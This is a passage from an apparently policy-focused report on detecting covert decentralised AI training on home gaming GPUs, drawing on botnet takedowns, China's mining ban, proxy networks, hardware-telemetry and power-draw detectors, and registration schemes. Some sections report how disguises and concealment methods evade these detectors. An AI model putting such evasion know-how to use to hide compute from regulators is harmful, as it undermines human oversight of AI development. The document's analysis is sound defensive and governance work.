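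Training pools may show less structure in their traffic than botnets do. Participants in INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates in a ring, so each one sent its data mainly to the next. Participants in Covenant-72B never had to contact each other directly. Pluralis' machines used a peer-to-peer directory that handled around 100,000 operations a minute, but most of their traffic went through routing programs and the company's own servers.

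### Tests on training traffic

No published study seems to have tested whether a network operator can distinguish decentralised language-model training from ordinary internet traffic. The closest work concerns *federated learning*, in which devices train a shared model without handing over their private data. In *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) used only the size, direction and timing of packets to try to tell which of two types of neural network the devices were training.

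The server and its clients ran on one PC, so the traffic never crossed a real network. Some recordings included web browsing as background noise. After training on 16 recordings, the best classifier identified all 23 test recordings correctly, and two others got 22 right. With so few tests, even a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of more than 10%. More importantly, every recording contained model training, so the study did not measure the false-alarm rate for homes where nobody was training a model.

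*FLARE* (2025) describes a similar test on wireless traffic and acknowledges that its method can't effectively distinguish unrelated traffic from federated learning. The method analyses segments of 250 to 300 seconds, which suits small models that exchange updates often. But a five-minute segment of INTELLECT-1's traffic would usually fall within a 38-minute period when the participants were computing alone.

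Claims about how well such traffic would blend in are also untested. Ansari writes that each participant's traffic can look just like traffic from non-AI work. Kryś and colleagues think data volumes and internet addresses could reveal a divided training run, but only if cloud providers shared information. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes traffic monitoring as weak against deliberate concealment. It estimates that sites with up to 16 H100-equivalents each could complete a run of more than 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 megabits per second of traffic, and notes that the average American home connection is faster, at 310 megabits per second for downloads and 57 for uploads.

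Comparing speeds leaves out how long the traffic lasts. A site running at 40 megabits per second around the clock would transfer about 430 gigabytes a day. Most homes reach high speeds only briefly, so such a site could stay well within its connection's capacity and still be among the provider's heaviest users. That group would also include people who run home servers or back up large video collections.

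An open pool could provide a first estimate of how often traffic analysis misses pool members and raises false alarms, with little extra work. Pluralis already records each machine's bandwidth use, and contributors could agree to let their internet providers compare those readings with flow records from other homes. The estimate would apply to a cooperating pool, and one that tried to hide would probably be harder to detect.

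### Counting members from the inside

Once investigators know how a hidden pool communicates, they can sometimes count its members by taking over the address the members report to. A team at the University of California, Santa Barbara did this with Torpig, a botnet that stole bank details. Stone-Gross and colleagues describe the takeover in *Your Botnet Is My Botnet* (2009):

1. The infected computers calculated new web addresses from the date and tried each in turn until a control server answered.
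2. The researchers worked out the calculation and registered addresses that the criminals had not yet bought.
3. From 25 January 2009, the infected computers reported to the researchers' server instead.
4. Ten days later, the criminals sent out an update that changed the calculation, and the researchers lost control.

During those ten days, the server received connections from 1,247,642 internet addresses. Each infected computer also sent an identifier derived largely from its hard disk, and after removing test machines and other researchers, the team counted about 182,800 computers. Counting addresses would have overstated the botnet's size nearly sevenfold because home internet addresses change, and one computer used 694 of them. Within a single hour, the number of addresses was close to the number of computers, so counting addresses over an hour is much more reliable than counting them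 over several days.

The error could badly mislead a regulator. At the same ratio, a pool of 35,000 gaming PCs would appear as about 240,000 addresses in ten days. No fixed correction would fix both this error and the opposite one in Pluralis' 2026 run, where 330 contributor machines were behind only 208 admitted addresses, presumably because some machines shared a connection.

Peer-to-peer botnets have no single address to take over, but investigators can crawl them, as they can an open pool's directory. A crawler misses computers behind home routers that block incoming connections. Rossow and colleagues (2013), who studied all the peer-to-peer botnets active at the time, estimated that 60% to 87% of the bots were unreachable for this reason. To count these computers, they also used *sensors*, fake members that wait for the others to contact them.

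One such botnet, ZeroAccess, was itself a compute pool, since it mined bitcoin on some of its victims' computers without their knowledge. The security company Symantec estimated in 2013 that the botnet had about 1.9 million computers. Symantec exploited a weakness in how the infected computers found each other and cut more than half a million of them off from the botnet's controllers.

A well-designed AI pool would be harder to enter. In Pluralis' network, for example, a crawler or sensor would need a signed credential. Someone who took over only the authorizer's web address could count the machines that tried to reach it but couldn't issue valid credentials. To count a concealed pool, investigators would usually have to seize the real server or find an insider.

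### China's mining ban as a field test

China's campaign against cryptocurrency mining shows how these methods work when a government uses them nationwide. In May 2021, a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and several provinces started closing mines within weeks. In a September notice, the national government banned new mining projects and told provinces to phase out existing ones.

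Electricity data probably mattered more than network traffic for finding the largest mines. A mine with thousands of machines draws megawatts day and night, and the power company knows where that electricity goes. In June 2021, Sichuan, a province with cheap hydropower, ordered power companies to cut off 26 suspected mining projects within days. Provinces could then use network traffic to look for smaller operations in offices, universities and homes.

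Most miners connect to a *mining pool*, a service that combines their work and shares the rewards. Pools' server addresses are often public. In autumn 2021, Jiangsu's communications regulator found 4,502 internet addresses in the province that were exchanging traffic with mining pools. Together they sent about 137 megabits per second, an average of 30 kilobits per second each. The regulator could detect so little traffic because it knew the pools' server addresses. By the estimate above, a home in Pluralis' 2026 run would have sent more than 1,000 times as much as one of these miners.

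Neighbouring Zhejiang screened nearly 4,700 IP addresses and linked 184 of them to 77 public bodies that it suspected of mining with public resources. Officials then had to inspect sites, because an IP address identifies a connection and its subscriber, but not the machine or the person who installed the software. Neither province published an estimate of how many miners it had missed.

National figures suggest that China as a whole missed many miners. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates where Bitcoin mining takes place from the addresses that miners use to connect to several large mining pools. Its estimate for China fell from 44% of the world total in May 2021 to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% in September and was still about 21% in December. That many machines are unlikely to have restarted within a month, and the Cambridge researchers thought it more likely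 that miners had kept working and hidden their locations. The estimates of zero were almost certainly wrong, although the ban did have a large effect, since Bitcoin's mining difficulty fell by 28% in a single adjustment that July.

Mining in China never disappeared. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the mining company Luxor put China's share at about 14% in its Hashrate Index, the third largest in the world. The analytics firm CryptoQuant estimated 15% to 20%. These figures depend partly on what miners reveal about their locations, so the true share could be higher.

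Jiangsu's success would be hard to repeat with a concealed AI pool. Mining pools advertise their servers to attract miners, but a concealed pool can keep its servers secret. Provinces could also assume that traffic to a mining pool meant mining, but large uploads to a cloud service have many innocent explanations. A regulator could use Jiangsu's method on open pools, and on unwitting pools if analysts had already examined their software, because it would have an address to search for.

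Power data would mainly help detect pools with large sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers hidden training sites with at least 16 H100-equivalents. The smallest would use about 20 times as much electricity as a typical household, which Parshall argues is enough to rule out a residential meter. One gaming card per home would use far less.

The Chinese case also depended on independent checks of official results. Researchers could tell that mining had survived because mining pools shared data on their users' locations and Bitcoin's difficulty could be used to estimate the worldwide total. If a government searched for undeclared AI pools and found none, researchers would have no comparable figure for checking whether it had missed any.

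## Signs on the device and the electricity meter

A pool can route its traffic through widely used services, but it still has to run on somebody's device. There it leaves program files on the disk, keeps a processor or graphics card busy, warms the room and adds to the electricity bill. Games and video editing have many of the same effects, so it is easier to notice that a machine is busy than to find out why.

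### Who can see what

| Who | What they can see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Running programs, load, heat, fan noise and the electricity bill | Work that runs while they are away |
| A security-software company | Known files and suspicious behaviour on its customers' machines | New programs, and programs the owner agreed to install |
| An app store | The code of apps that developers submit | Anything people install from elsewhere |
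| The operating-system maker | Installed apps, which it can often disable | Devices that run an uncertified copy of the system |
| The electricity company | The household's total consumption | Which appliance used it |

A device's owner is best placed to notice signs of pooled computing, but members of a concealed pool know why their graphics cards are hot and keep quiet about it. Local signs are therefore most useful for detecting unwitting pools, whose members would object if they knew. These signs can also help a member of a hidden-purpose pool check what the card is doing.

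### How ESEA's subscribers noticed

ESEA's bitcoin mining in 2013 is the best-documented case of gaming graphics cards being pooled without their owners' knowledge. The client software was meant to catch cheats, so it had full administrative access to subscribers' computers. The New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint* alleges that an employee used that access to mine from 12 to 30 April, only while the owners were away from their computers. The company and its co-founder denied the allegations when they settled.

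Owners still noticed signs of a problem. According to WeLiveSecurity (2013), one wrote on the company's forum that the graphics card was more than 90% busy while the computer was idle, with temperatures in the high 60s to low 70s. CIO reported that other subscribers had recently complained about overheating and antivirus warnings. People became suspicious but could not identify the cause from these signs alone. On 1 May, members examined the client and found mining code in it, and the company removed the code the same day.

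GameSpot's *E-Sports Entertainment agrees on settlement with the state of New Jersey* reports that the state alleged the client had taken control of more than 14,000 computers. The company first put its earnings at $280, then corrected this to $3,602, or about 26 cents per computer. It settled for $1 million, of which it had to pay $325,000 as long as it kept to the terms.

A pool of 35,000 gaming cards, the minimum estimated for reaching 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, would be two and a half times as large as ESEA's and would have to run more than five times as long. That gives owners many more chances to notice. The run would last 3.5 million member-days (35,000 × 100). If an owner made an informed public complaint on only one member-day in a million, the chance of at least one complaint would be

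1 − e^(−3.5) ≈ 97%

The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration, and it would be lower for owners who expect their machines to run hot or have something to hide. Microsoft (2014) described malware that installed a bitcoin miner along with pirated copies of popular games. Players are an obvious target because they own graphics cards, and they may blame a demanding new game for the heat. Those who pirated the game may also hesitate to ask the publisher for help.

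### What home-proxy networks show

The largest recent networks of devices used without their owners' knowledge pool internet connections instead of computing power. A *residential proxy* service rents out home connections, so a customer's traffic appears to come from a household. Customers include market researchers, who use these services legally, and criminals hiding the source of their traffic.

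One of these services, 911 S5, recruited Windows PCs through free VPN programs. Researchers at the Université de Sherbrooke found in 2022 that users had unknowingly agreed to share their connections by accepting the terms of use. The most common antivirus programs did not detect the software, but a simple sign of infection on the machine was one of two background programs with recognisable names. Some computers had these programs even though nobody had intentionally installed the VPN.

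The Sherbrooke team counted about 120,000 PCs that the service was offering for rent at the time, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2022). The US Department of Justice later described a network of millions of computers associated with more than 19 million internet addresses, but its figures cover 2014 to July 2022 and include every address a machine had used.

A newer network, Popa, had forced millions of TV boxes to relay other people's traffic for four years before security firms linked it to NetNut, a proxy provider owned by a publicly traded Israeli company. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported this in June 2026, and the FBI seized hundreds of NetNut's web domains two weeks later. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) explains that some devices came with the malware already installed, while others joined the network when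 their owners installed an app that contained hidden proxy code.

Google also reports that Play Protect, Android's built-in security service, warned users about apps containing NetNut's code and disabled those apps. Google could do this only on certified devices, and many cheap TV boxes are not certified. In November 2026, Google announced that it had helped dismantle another network, made up of more than 1.3 million TV boxes sold with malicious software already installed. Two days later, KrebsOnSecurity reported that several White House staffers were using computers or phones that rented out their internet connections.

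These cases show that bundled software can enrol millions of home devices for years without most owners noticing. They are much weaker evidence that a computing pool could stay hidden for as long. Relaying traffic takes little processing power, so a proxy doesn't make a device hot or slow. TV boxes lack the graphics cards and memory that AI training needs. A training pool would use devices whose owners are more likely to monitor temperatures and frame rates, and it would run them at heavy load for half the day. ESEA's miner, which put a load on graphics cards, lasted less than three weeks.

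### Detectors that read the hardware

Software can look for heavy computing more systematically than an owner can. Processors have *hardware counters* that record events such as completed instructions and memory accesses, and graphics cards report their load, temperature and power use. A program that repeats the same calculation for hours produces a fairly regular pattern in these readings, regardless of its file name.

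In 2019, Gangwal and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise hidden mining on a computer from its hardware counters. They expected that miners could avoid detection by limiting their activity, but would earn less as a result. In tests, the network detector XMR-Ray caught almost 99% of mining traffic. Hidden mining is comparatively easy to detect because it repeats a few well-known calculations, whereas AI training is more varied.

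Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a graphics card's own readings can show when it is training a model. They recorded nine measurements once a second, including load, memory use, power, temperature and traffic to the rest of the computer. The readings do not include the model or its data. They used readings from 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia GPU, including a laptop card and two desktop gaming cards, and built a classifier to separate training from everything else.

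The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of the 30-second stretches it examined. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. Shortening the stretches to five seconds made almost no difference. A version trained only on the other eight kinds of GPU made no errors on any of the three consumer cards, which suggests that a detector would not need examples from every GPU model on the market.

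Training a model on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as only running the model on it. After the model has processed the text, training has to work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the first pass. Someone hiding a training run can slow it down or mix it with other work, but cannot leave this step out.

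Disguises reduced accuracy. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises and retrained the classifier on them. When they left one kind of disguise out of the retraining, the classifier still caught at least 98% of disguised runs on machines with several GPUs. It did worse on single cards, and caught only 43% to 87% of runs whose disguise exploited knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked. The weaker results are the relevant ones for a pool of gaming PCs, which consists mostly of single cards.

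The classifier also needs unaltered readings, and the researchers assume hardware that prevents the operator from tampering with them. Gaming cards do not have such hardware, but this matters less when the owner wants to know what the card is doing. A member of a pool that hides its purpose could run such a classifier on their card and learn whether the "rendering jobs" were really training a model.

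The biggest gap for home use is that the tests included no gaming, which is the most common reason for a gaming card to run at full power. The other work included scientific calculations, cryptocurrency mining, 3D rendering and video processing. The 3.06% false-alarm rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the classifier would flag gamers.

### Training visible in a data centre's power supply

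A meter outside the computer is harder to tamper with. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether an inspector could recognise training from a whole facility's power draw. When many chips train a model together, they compute for a fraction of a second and then exchange results. Their power use falls by about 30% during each exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Running a finished model for many users lacks this steady rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

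Slow or overheated chips make the rhythm drift, so the detector has to follow it:

1. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. It calculates how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency in each frame.
3. It looks for a path through the frames that stays on a strong frequency and changes gradually.
4. It flags the facility if the path's score is above a threshold.

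The score is

V = (1/n) × (Σ L − λ Σ |Δk|)

where n is the number of frames, L measures how far the chosen frequency stands out in each frame, Δk is the number of steps the frequency moves between frames (each a sixteenth of a cycle per second) and λ, set to 1, is the penalty for each step. The researchers chose the threshold so that ordinary use of a model would exceed it in 1% of five-minute windows.

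At that false-alarm rate, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them. A simpler test for one fixed frequency caught 98% when the rhythm was perfectly steady, but only 59% when it drifted slightly. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of hiding a run. Only one concealed a large share of the windows, and in small experiments it required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. Over a full day of monitoring, the detector caught at least 87% of the runs that used this method.

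A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate per window would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent facility. For long runs, the researchers combined the windows and reduced the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per day. All of these power readings came from a simulated data centre. The researchers based their model of training on published measurements, but they have not checked their model of ordinary use against real measurements. The detector also responds to any load with a similar cycle, so an alarm would be a reason to inspect the facility.

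Measuring how much computing took place is harder than noticing it. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) considered an operator who declares some work and secretly does more. The energy needed for an operation depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's settings, none of which appear on an outside meter. In the worst case on A100 chips, an inspector using power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because a chip performs more operations per second in some formats than in others. An inspector with much more authority, such as the ability to rerun the declared work under known conditions, could reduce it to about 6%. An electricity bill is therefore a poor way to check whether a pool has passed a compute threshold.

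### Why a household meter is harder

The data-centre method needs at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, it detected only 33% of training runs, and at one every two seconds it did no better than guessing. Smart meters in homes typically record a total every 15 minutes to an hour, which is at least 1,800 times too slow for this method.

A faster meter might not help much, because the rhythm comes from many chips pausing together. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed a single A100's power draw by only about 0.4%, or a watt or two. A fridge switching on would hide a change that small. Members of a home pool may also compute alone for 20 or 40 minutes between exchanges, without the one-second pauses.

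The electricity company would still see the total go up. A PC that draws an extra 450 watts while working for the pool, and does so half the time, would add 5.4 kilowatt-hours a day, nearly a fifth of what an average American home consumes. But a 1,500-watt electric heater uses as much in under four hours, and so does an electric car on a short daily commute, so the company would have no particular reason to suspect a graphics card.

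All 35,000 members together would draw an average of about 8 megawatts. A load that size at one site would be conspicuous, and similar loads helped Chinese provinces find bitcoin mines. Spread over 35,000 homes, it would raise each home's electricity bill only slightly.

Gaming is the activity most easily confused with pooled compute. A demanding game can keep the same card at the same power for an entire evening, and people who own such cards tend to play such games. Timing might separate the two, since a pool that runs 12 hours a day has to use many hours when the owner is asleep or at work. But some owners render video or run their own AI models overnight, and no published study seems to have measured how many innocent homes such a detector would flag.

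A meter on one socket would exclude other appliances from the reading. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop gaming PC into a consumer smart plug to check the power readings from its card, and an owner could do the same. Only someone with access to the home can install such a meter, so it would be more useful to a suspicious owner or an inspector than to an electricity company searching for unknown pools.

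### 35,000 members among 100 million homes

A detector that works well in a laboratory can perform badly when almost everyone it examines is innocent. Suppose a country has 100 million homes with one device each, and 35,000 of them belong to a pool. A detector catches 95% of members and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is better than any result so far for AI training on home devices. It flags

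- 0.95 × 35,000 = 33,250 members
- 0.001 × 99,965,000 ≈ 100,000 innocent homes

Three out of four flagged homes are innocent. The table shows how this share changes with a different detector. The last row uses the rates from the telemetry experiment, as if each home were judged once.

| Members caught | False-alarm rate | Members flagged | Innocent homes flagged | Members among flagged homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
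| 95% | 0.1% | 33,250 | 100,000 | 25% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 34,650 | 100,000 | 26% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 33,250 | 50,000 | 40% |
| 98.9% | 3.06% | 34,600 | 3.06 million | 1% |

Detecting a larger share of the participating homes barely improves the list of flagged homes, because nearly all the errors are innocent homes flagged by mistake. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more, but even at 0.05% most flagged homes are innocent. The problem is worse for a small pool. If only 350 homes took part, enough to reach 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, the first detector would flag about 330 of them along with the same 100,000 innocent homes.

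Such a list could be a reasonable guide to where to look next, but no authority could fairly punish people based on it.

### Random inspections

An inspectorate with no detector could inspect homes at random. If a share p of homes belongs to the pool and an inspection never misses a member, the chance of finding at least one member in n inspections is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for catching a cheat by checking some of their results.

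With 35,000 members in 100 million homes, p is 0.00035. For a 95% chance of finding a member, the inspectorate needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00035) ≈ 8,600

That is a lot of home visits, but a tiny fraction of the country's homes. The same number would be enough in a country of any size with the same share of members. If inspectors recognised only 80% of the members they visited, they would need about 10,700 visits. For a pool of 350 homes, the number rises to roughly 860,000.

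Inspectors would need far fewer visits if they chose homes more carefully. If only 20 million homes had a graphics card strong enough to be useful and the inspectors knew which ones, about 1,700 visits would be enough. They would need only 11 if they started from the detector's list, in which a quarter of the homes are members. A detector that is far too unreliable to identify individual members can therefore reduce the number of inspections several hundredfold.

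The calculation assumes that inspectors can enter every home they choose. If owners could refuse, those knowingly taking part in a concealed pool would be the most likely to do so, and a series of clean inspections would be weak evidence that no pool existed. This problem doesn't arise when owners don't know their devices are in a pool, because they have no reason to refuse.

Random inspections also give a rough estimate of a pool's size. In 8,600 visits, inspectors would find an average of three members of a pool this size. But if they found exactly three, the pool could plausibly have between about 7,000 and 100,000 members.

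### Estimating size from two lists

Two incomplete lists can give a better estimate, by the same method that researchers can apply to repeated crawls of a pool's directory. Suppose a security-software company finds 7,000 members among its customers and an internet provider separately identifies 5,000. If 1,000 homes appear on both lists, the provider's list contains one-seventh of the members the security company found. If it also contains one-seventh of the whole pool, the pool has

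7,000 × 5,000 / 1,000 = 35,000 members

With an overlap of 1,000, chance alone would shift this estimate by about 5% in either direction. Lists of 700 and 500 with ten homes in common give the same estimate, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 73,000.

The larger danger is that the lists are related. If customers of the security company are more likely than other members to appear on the provider's list, the overlap is too large and the estimate too small. An overlap of 2,000 instead of 1,000 would halve the estimate to 17,500. False alarms also distort the estimate, so investigators should put only confirmed members on the lists.

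Such an estimate can go badly wrong with internet addresses, as the proxy networks show. Layer3 Intel, a company that tracks proxy services commercially, counted about 33 million NetNut addresses in a month in *Measuring the NetNut takedown* (2026). It also counted 38.5 million at a competitor, Bright Data, and found 12.9 million on both lists. The formula would give a total of about 99 million addresses, but that number means very little because proxy companies resell one another's connections, so the lists are not independent, and because addresses pass from one home to another.

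The address count is also a poor measure of the number of devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group estimated that NetNut had at least 2 million devices and called the size of such networks "extremely challenging" to estimate. The monthly address count is about 16 times that figure. Counts over shorter periods are closer to the device estimate, as with the Torpig botnet. Layer3 Intel saw about 1.2 million addresses in an hour, and Lumen, an American network operator, saw nearly 1.5 million Popa addresses a day.

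As with crawls, the two lists should come from about the same time, because their overlap fades quickly. In Layer3 Intel's data from before the takedown, 86% of the NetNut addresses last seen one or two days before a cut-off date of 4 June reappeared on other proxy networks within the next two weeks. Only 37% of those last seen 14 to 30 days before the cut-off did. If address changes hid half of the true matches in the example above, the estimate would double to 70,000. An identifier tied to the device would avoid this error, but investigators usually need access to the device or the coordinator's records to get one.

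### Linking devices to a common coordinator

Investigators can check which servers the flagged homes contact, for example in an internet provider's flow records. Members of a pool all have to get their work from somewhere, so they may contact some of the same servers. This is less likely among innocent homes, which set off a detector for unrelated reasons.

Suppose 90% of the flagged members contact the same server, but only one in 1,000 of the innocent flagged homes does. Keeping only the homes that contact it would leave about 29,900 members and 100 innocent homes. The share of members on the list would rise from 25% to more than 99%, compared with 40% from halving the detector's false-alarm rate.

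Investigators don't need to know the server in advance, because they can look for one with an unusually high share of flagged visitors. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about ten of the 10,000 ordinary homes contacting a server would be flagged. If only members contacted the coordinator's server, 95% of its visitors would be flagged. This works even for the pool of 350 homes, for which the detector's list alone was almost useless, because more than 330 of the server's 350 visitors would be flagged.

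Lumen finds proxy networks in a similar way. Its researchers look for unusual clusters in traffic across the company's international network, and they investigate when many routers of the same make start contacting one server. The company tracks more than 30 malicious proxy networks, which together have nearly 20 million addresses a day.

Shared servers can also connect software that appears unrelated. eSecurity Planet's *Google Disrupts Major Residential Proxy Network IPIDEA* reports that IPIDEA, a proxy network Google disrupted in January 2026, paid app developers to include its software kits, which it offered under several brand names. According to The Hacker News (2026), devices with any of four kits first contacted one server, which directed them to a second group of servers for work. Google found about 7,400 servers in the second group and a large overlap between the kits' systems.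 Examining only one kit would have revealed only part of the network.

A shared server is weaker evidence if many innocent people use it too. If a pool of 35,000 were coordinated through a cloud service with 10 million household users, about 43,000 of those users would be flagged, instead of the 10,000 expected by chance, so the pool would still be detectable. A pool of 350 would be too small to notice in the total. If a pool's members pass work directly to one another, there may be no single server to find, and investigators would have to look for groups of flagged homes that contact each other.

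Gamers also complicate this method because their false alarms are correlated. Thousands of people who play the same demanding game have hot graphics cards and contact the same company's servers, so the game could look like a coordinator. Investigators can compare its players with players of similar games, or examine the software on a few of the flagged machines. Neither check would automatically clear a game company, since ESEA's mining code was inside its official client.

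## Registration, informants and inspection

Any detector that screens homes flags some innocent ones. Authorities can avoid most of these errors by starting with the people and companies a pool depends on, such as those who assign the work, sell the chips, rent out the capacity or make the payments.

| Tool | What triggers it | Evidence it yields | Pools it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering coordinators | A pool passes a set size | A responsible person, a stated purpose, expected compute | Open pools, and hidden-purpose pools run by companies |
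| Registering chips | Manufacture, sale or transfer | Who owns which chips, but not what they compute | In principle any pool, but none if consumer cards are exempt |
| Customer checks | A customer rents more than a set amount | Identity, stated purpose and hours used | Hidden-purpose pools run through marketplaces |
| Rewards for informants | An insider decides to report | Names, messages, software, sometimes the purpose | Concealed pools, and others whose staff know the secret |
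| Financial investigation | Unusual payments or purchases | Who pays whom | Pools that pay members or software distributors |
| Inspection | Suspicion or random selection | Software, models, logs, membership lists | Any pool, once inspectors know where to go |

### Registering coordinators

Registering a pool's coordinator is easier than registering its thousands of members, and the coordinator knows more. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring this. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the compute threshold, and a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. But this duty concerns the model, and no government seems to keep a register of pools.

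A register could require the coordinator of any pool above a set size to give a name and address, the pool's purpose, its expected training compute and a hash of its software. To check these entries, the regulator could compare them with the pool's public statistics or rerun samples of its training. The size threshold would be hard to define, because one based on raw capacity would also cover protein-folding projects, while one based on training compute would depend on figures the coordinator reports.

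The regulator would easily find the first entrants. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the six most prominent start-ups in decentralised training had raised about $145 million in venture capital. Companies like these have offices and staff, and their investors would want them to obey the law.

A register could also help against coordinators who stay off it. If failing to register were an offence, a prosecutor would have to prove that the pool existed and was large enough to require registration, but not what it was training. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about treaties, in which states could agree to treat refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation.

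The law would still have to define who controls a pool. Under Baker and colleagues' definition, a large computing cluster can span many locations, but a single entity must control it. The coordinator of a home pool decides what the cards compute, but each owner can leave at any time. A law based on who owns the chips would therefore miss the pool, while one based on who directs the work would cover it. Neither rule identifies anyone to register if a protocol runs without a central party. Kryś and colleagues warn that such a network would have "no obvious point of accountability". So far, somebody has always published the software, admitted the machines or run the servers through which they join, and a law could require these people to register.

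### Registering chips

A chip register lists each chip's owner and, in most proposals, its location. Aarne and Petrie would also register data centres, chip factories and the machines that make chips. Inspectors would visit a random sample of registered owners to check that they still have their chips and have not built them into an undeclared cluster. For chips already in use, Aarne and Petrie suggest a census based on manufacturers' records.

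Registration suits data-centre chips because a few companies own most of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which classifies ways of enforcing AI treaties, cites Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips could be traced to a company. Finding the buildings is harder. Epoch AI had identified facilities housing about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train frontier models. Governments could therefore track these companies' purchases even if the chips went to many sites.

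A register of gaming cards would become outdated unless each buyer and seller reported every sale. Manufacturers ship tens of millions of desktop graphics cards a year, and many owners later sell theirs privately. Canada tried a similar register for household rifles and shotguns. The government expected its firearms programme to cost taxpayers C$2 million after fees, but in 2002 the auditor general projected a cost of about C$1 billion by 2005. Parliament abolished the rifle and shotgun register in 2012.

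### Should consumer cards be exempt?

Rahman and Tajdari note that most proposals for governing AI hardware leave out consumer devices. Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude them, and leave it to later research to determine whether these devices could be used to break an agreement. But they mention that low-bandwidth training methods are bringing large computations within reach of consumer GPUs.

Baker and colleagues warn that low thresholds could intrude on consumer hardware. They calculate that 100 high-end gaming GPUs match about 33 H100s in computing power. One proposed treaty would require registration of any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. At Baker and colleagues' rate, that is about 48 gaming cards, so the treaty could unintentionally apply to a large gaming café if it counted consumer cards.

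Aarne and Petrie argue for exempting consumer GPUs, provided that governments make some effort to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. Their argument has several parts:

- Intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would quickly notice a state or large company that used consumer cards on a large scale. Distributors could also be asked to show that a random sample of cards went to ordinary customers.
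- The more of the world's supply one buyer acquired, the more obvious the purchases would become.
- Criminals could still get enough cards to adapt or run a model, but would be unlikely to obtain the most powerful models to run on them.
- Recalling cards already in people's homes would be impractical, so rules for new cards would do little to stop determined criminals while burdening everyone else.

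For newly made cards, they also suggest the cheaper option of encouraging manufacturers to limit what most consumer chips can do, as games console makers already do.

The claim about stockpiling is open to dispute. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* simulated how many consumer GPUs Chinese buyers could acquire and concluded that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions over ten years. Better enforcement, it found, would cut that number to about a third. The cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs. US export rules allow exceptions for chips that are not "designed or marketed for use in data centers", so part of this trade could be legal. But IAPS considers its largest scenario implausible because buying that many cards would probably lead the US to tighten its rules. That supports Aarne and Petrie's view that governments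 would notice a very large stockpile, though perhaps not before the buyer had acquired a useful number of cards.

Neither analysis concerns cards that thousands of people already own. The members of a home pool are ordinary customers who bought their cards one at a time, mostly to play games, so they would not stand out if a regulator checked a random sample of sales. The limited supply of cards does not help much either, because a pool could pass the EU threshold with as few as about 35,000 cards, a tiny share of those in homes.

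Aarne and Petrie deal separately with training on large numbers of home computers. They think it unlikely that this will ever produce models that are very powerful by the standards of the time. Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil likewise told Transformer that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible. They are probably right about frontier models for now, but a pool far behind the leading companies could still reach a fixed legal threshold.

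The argument about burden is stronger for a home pool. A register would have to cover tens of millions of gamers to find 35,000 members, and it would show only that they owned graphics cards, which is no secret. Exempting the cards therefore makes sense. Governments could still require the coordinator to register, since the reasons for exempting gamers don't apply to someone who directs thousands of their machines.

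Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues that regulators cannot treat AI separately from other computing. According to *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024), what people call AI is an outgrowth of devices, networks, data and software that have developed together for decades. Governing it would mean controlling the production of chips and other devices, cloud services, the internet and the distribution of software. Mueller thinks such controls could harm free expression, competition and experimentation. Mueller's later paper, *It's just distributed computing*, describes AI as a general function of distributed computing.

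This goes too far for data centres. The leading AI chips are specialised, expensive and held by few owners, so a government can regulate them without regulating most other computers. But Mueller's description fits home pools well. A home graphics card can run games, edit video, simulate protein folding and train models, and ordinary networking software joins it to other cards. Any rule to control AI training on home cards would affect nearly everything else people do with them.

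### Customer checks and divided workloads

A marketplace for home graphics cards could collect the same information about its customers that cloud companies already have. Ansari describes "know your customer" checks, modelled on banking, in which a company verifies who a customer is, who ultimately owns the business and what the computing is for. The company can also add up each customer's hours and raise a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold, without reading the customer's code or data. Ansari considers billing records usable for this today and expects formal customer checks to be practical soon. The main gap is that a customer can divide the work among several companies, none of which sees the total.

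If such a customer bought enough compute to reach the EU threshold through a single marketplace, the operator would know that the order was huge, even if the cards' owners did not. A pool of 35,000 strong gaming cards that work half the time for 100 days uses 42 million card-hours. io.net's reported volume is "tens of thousands" of compute hours a month, and even at 90,000 it would take nearly 40 years to reach that total. On Salad, the customer would need more than half of the cards listed as active each day.

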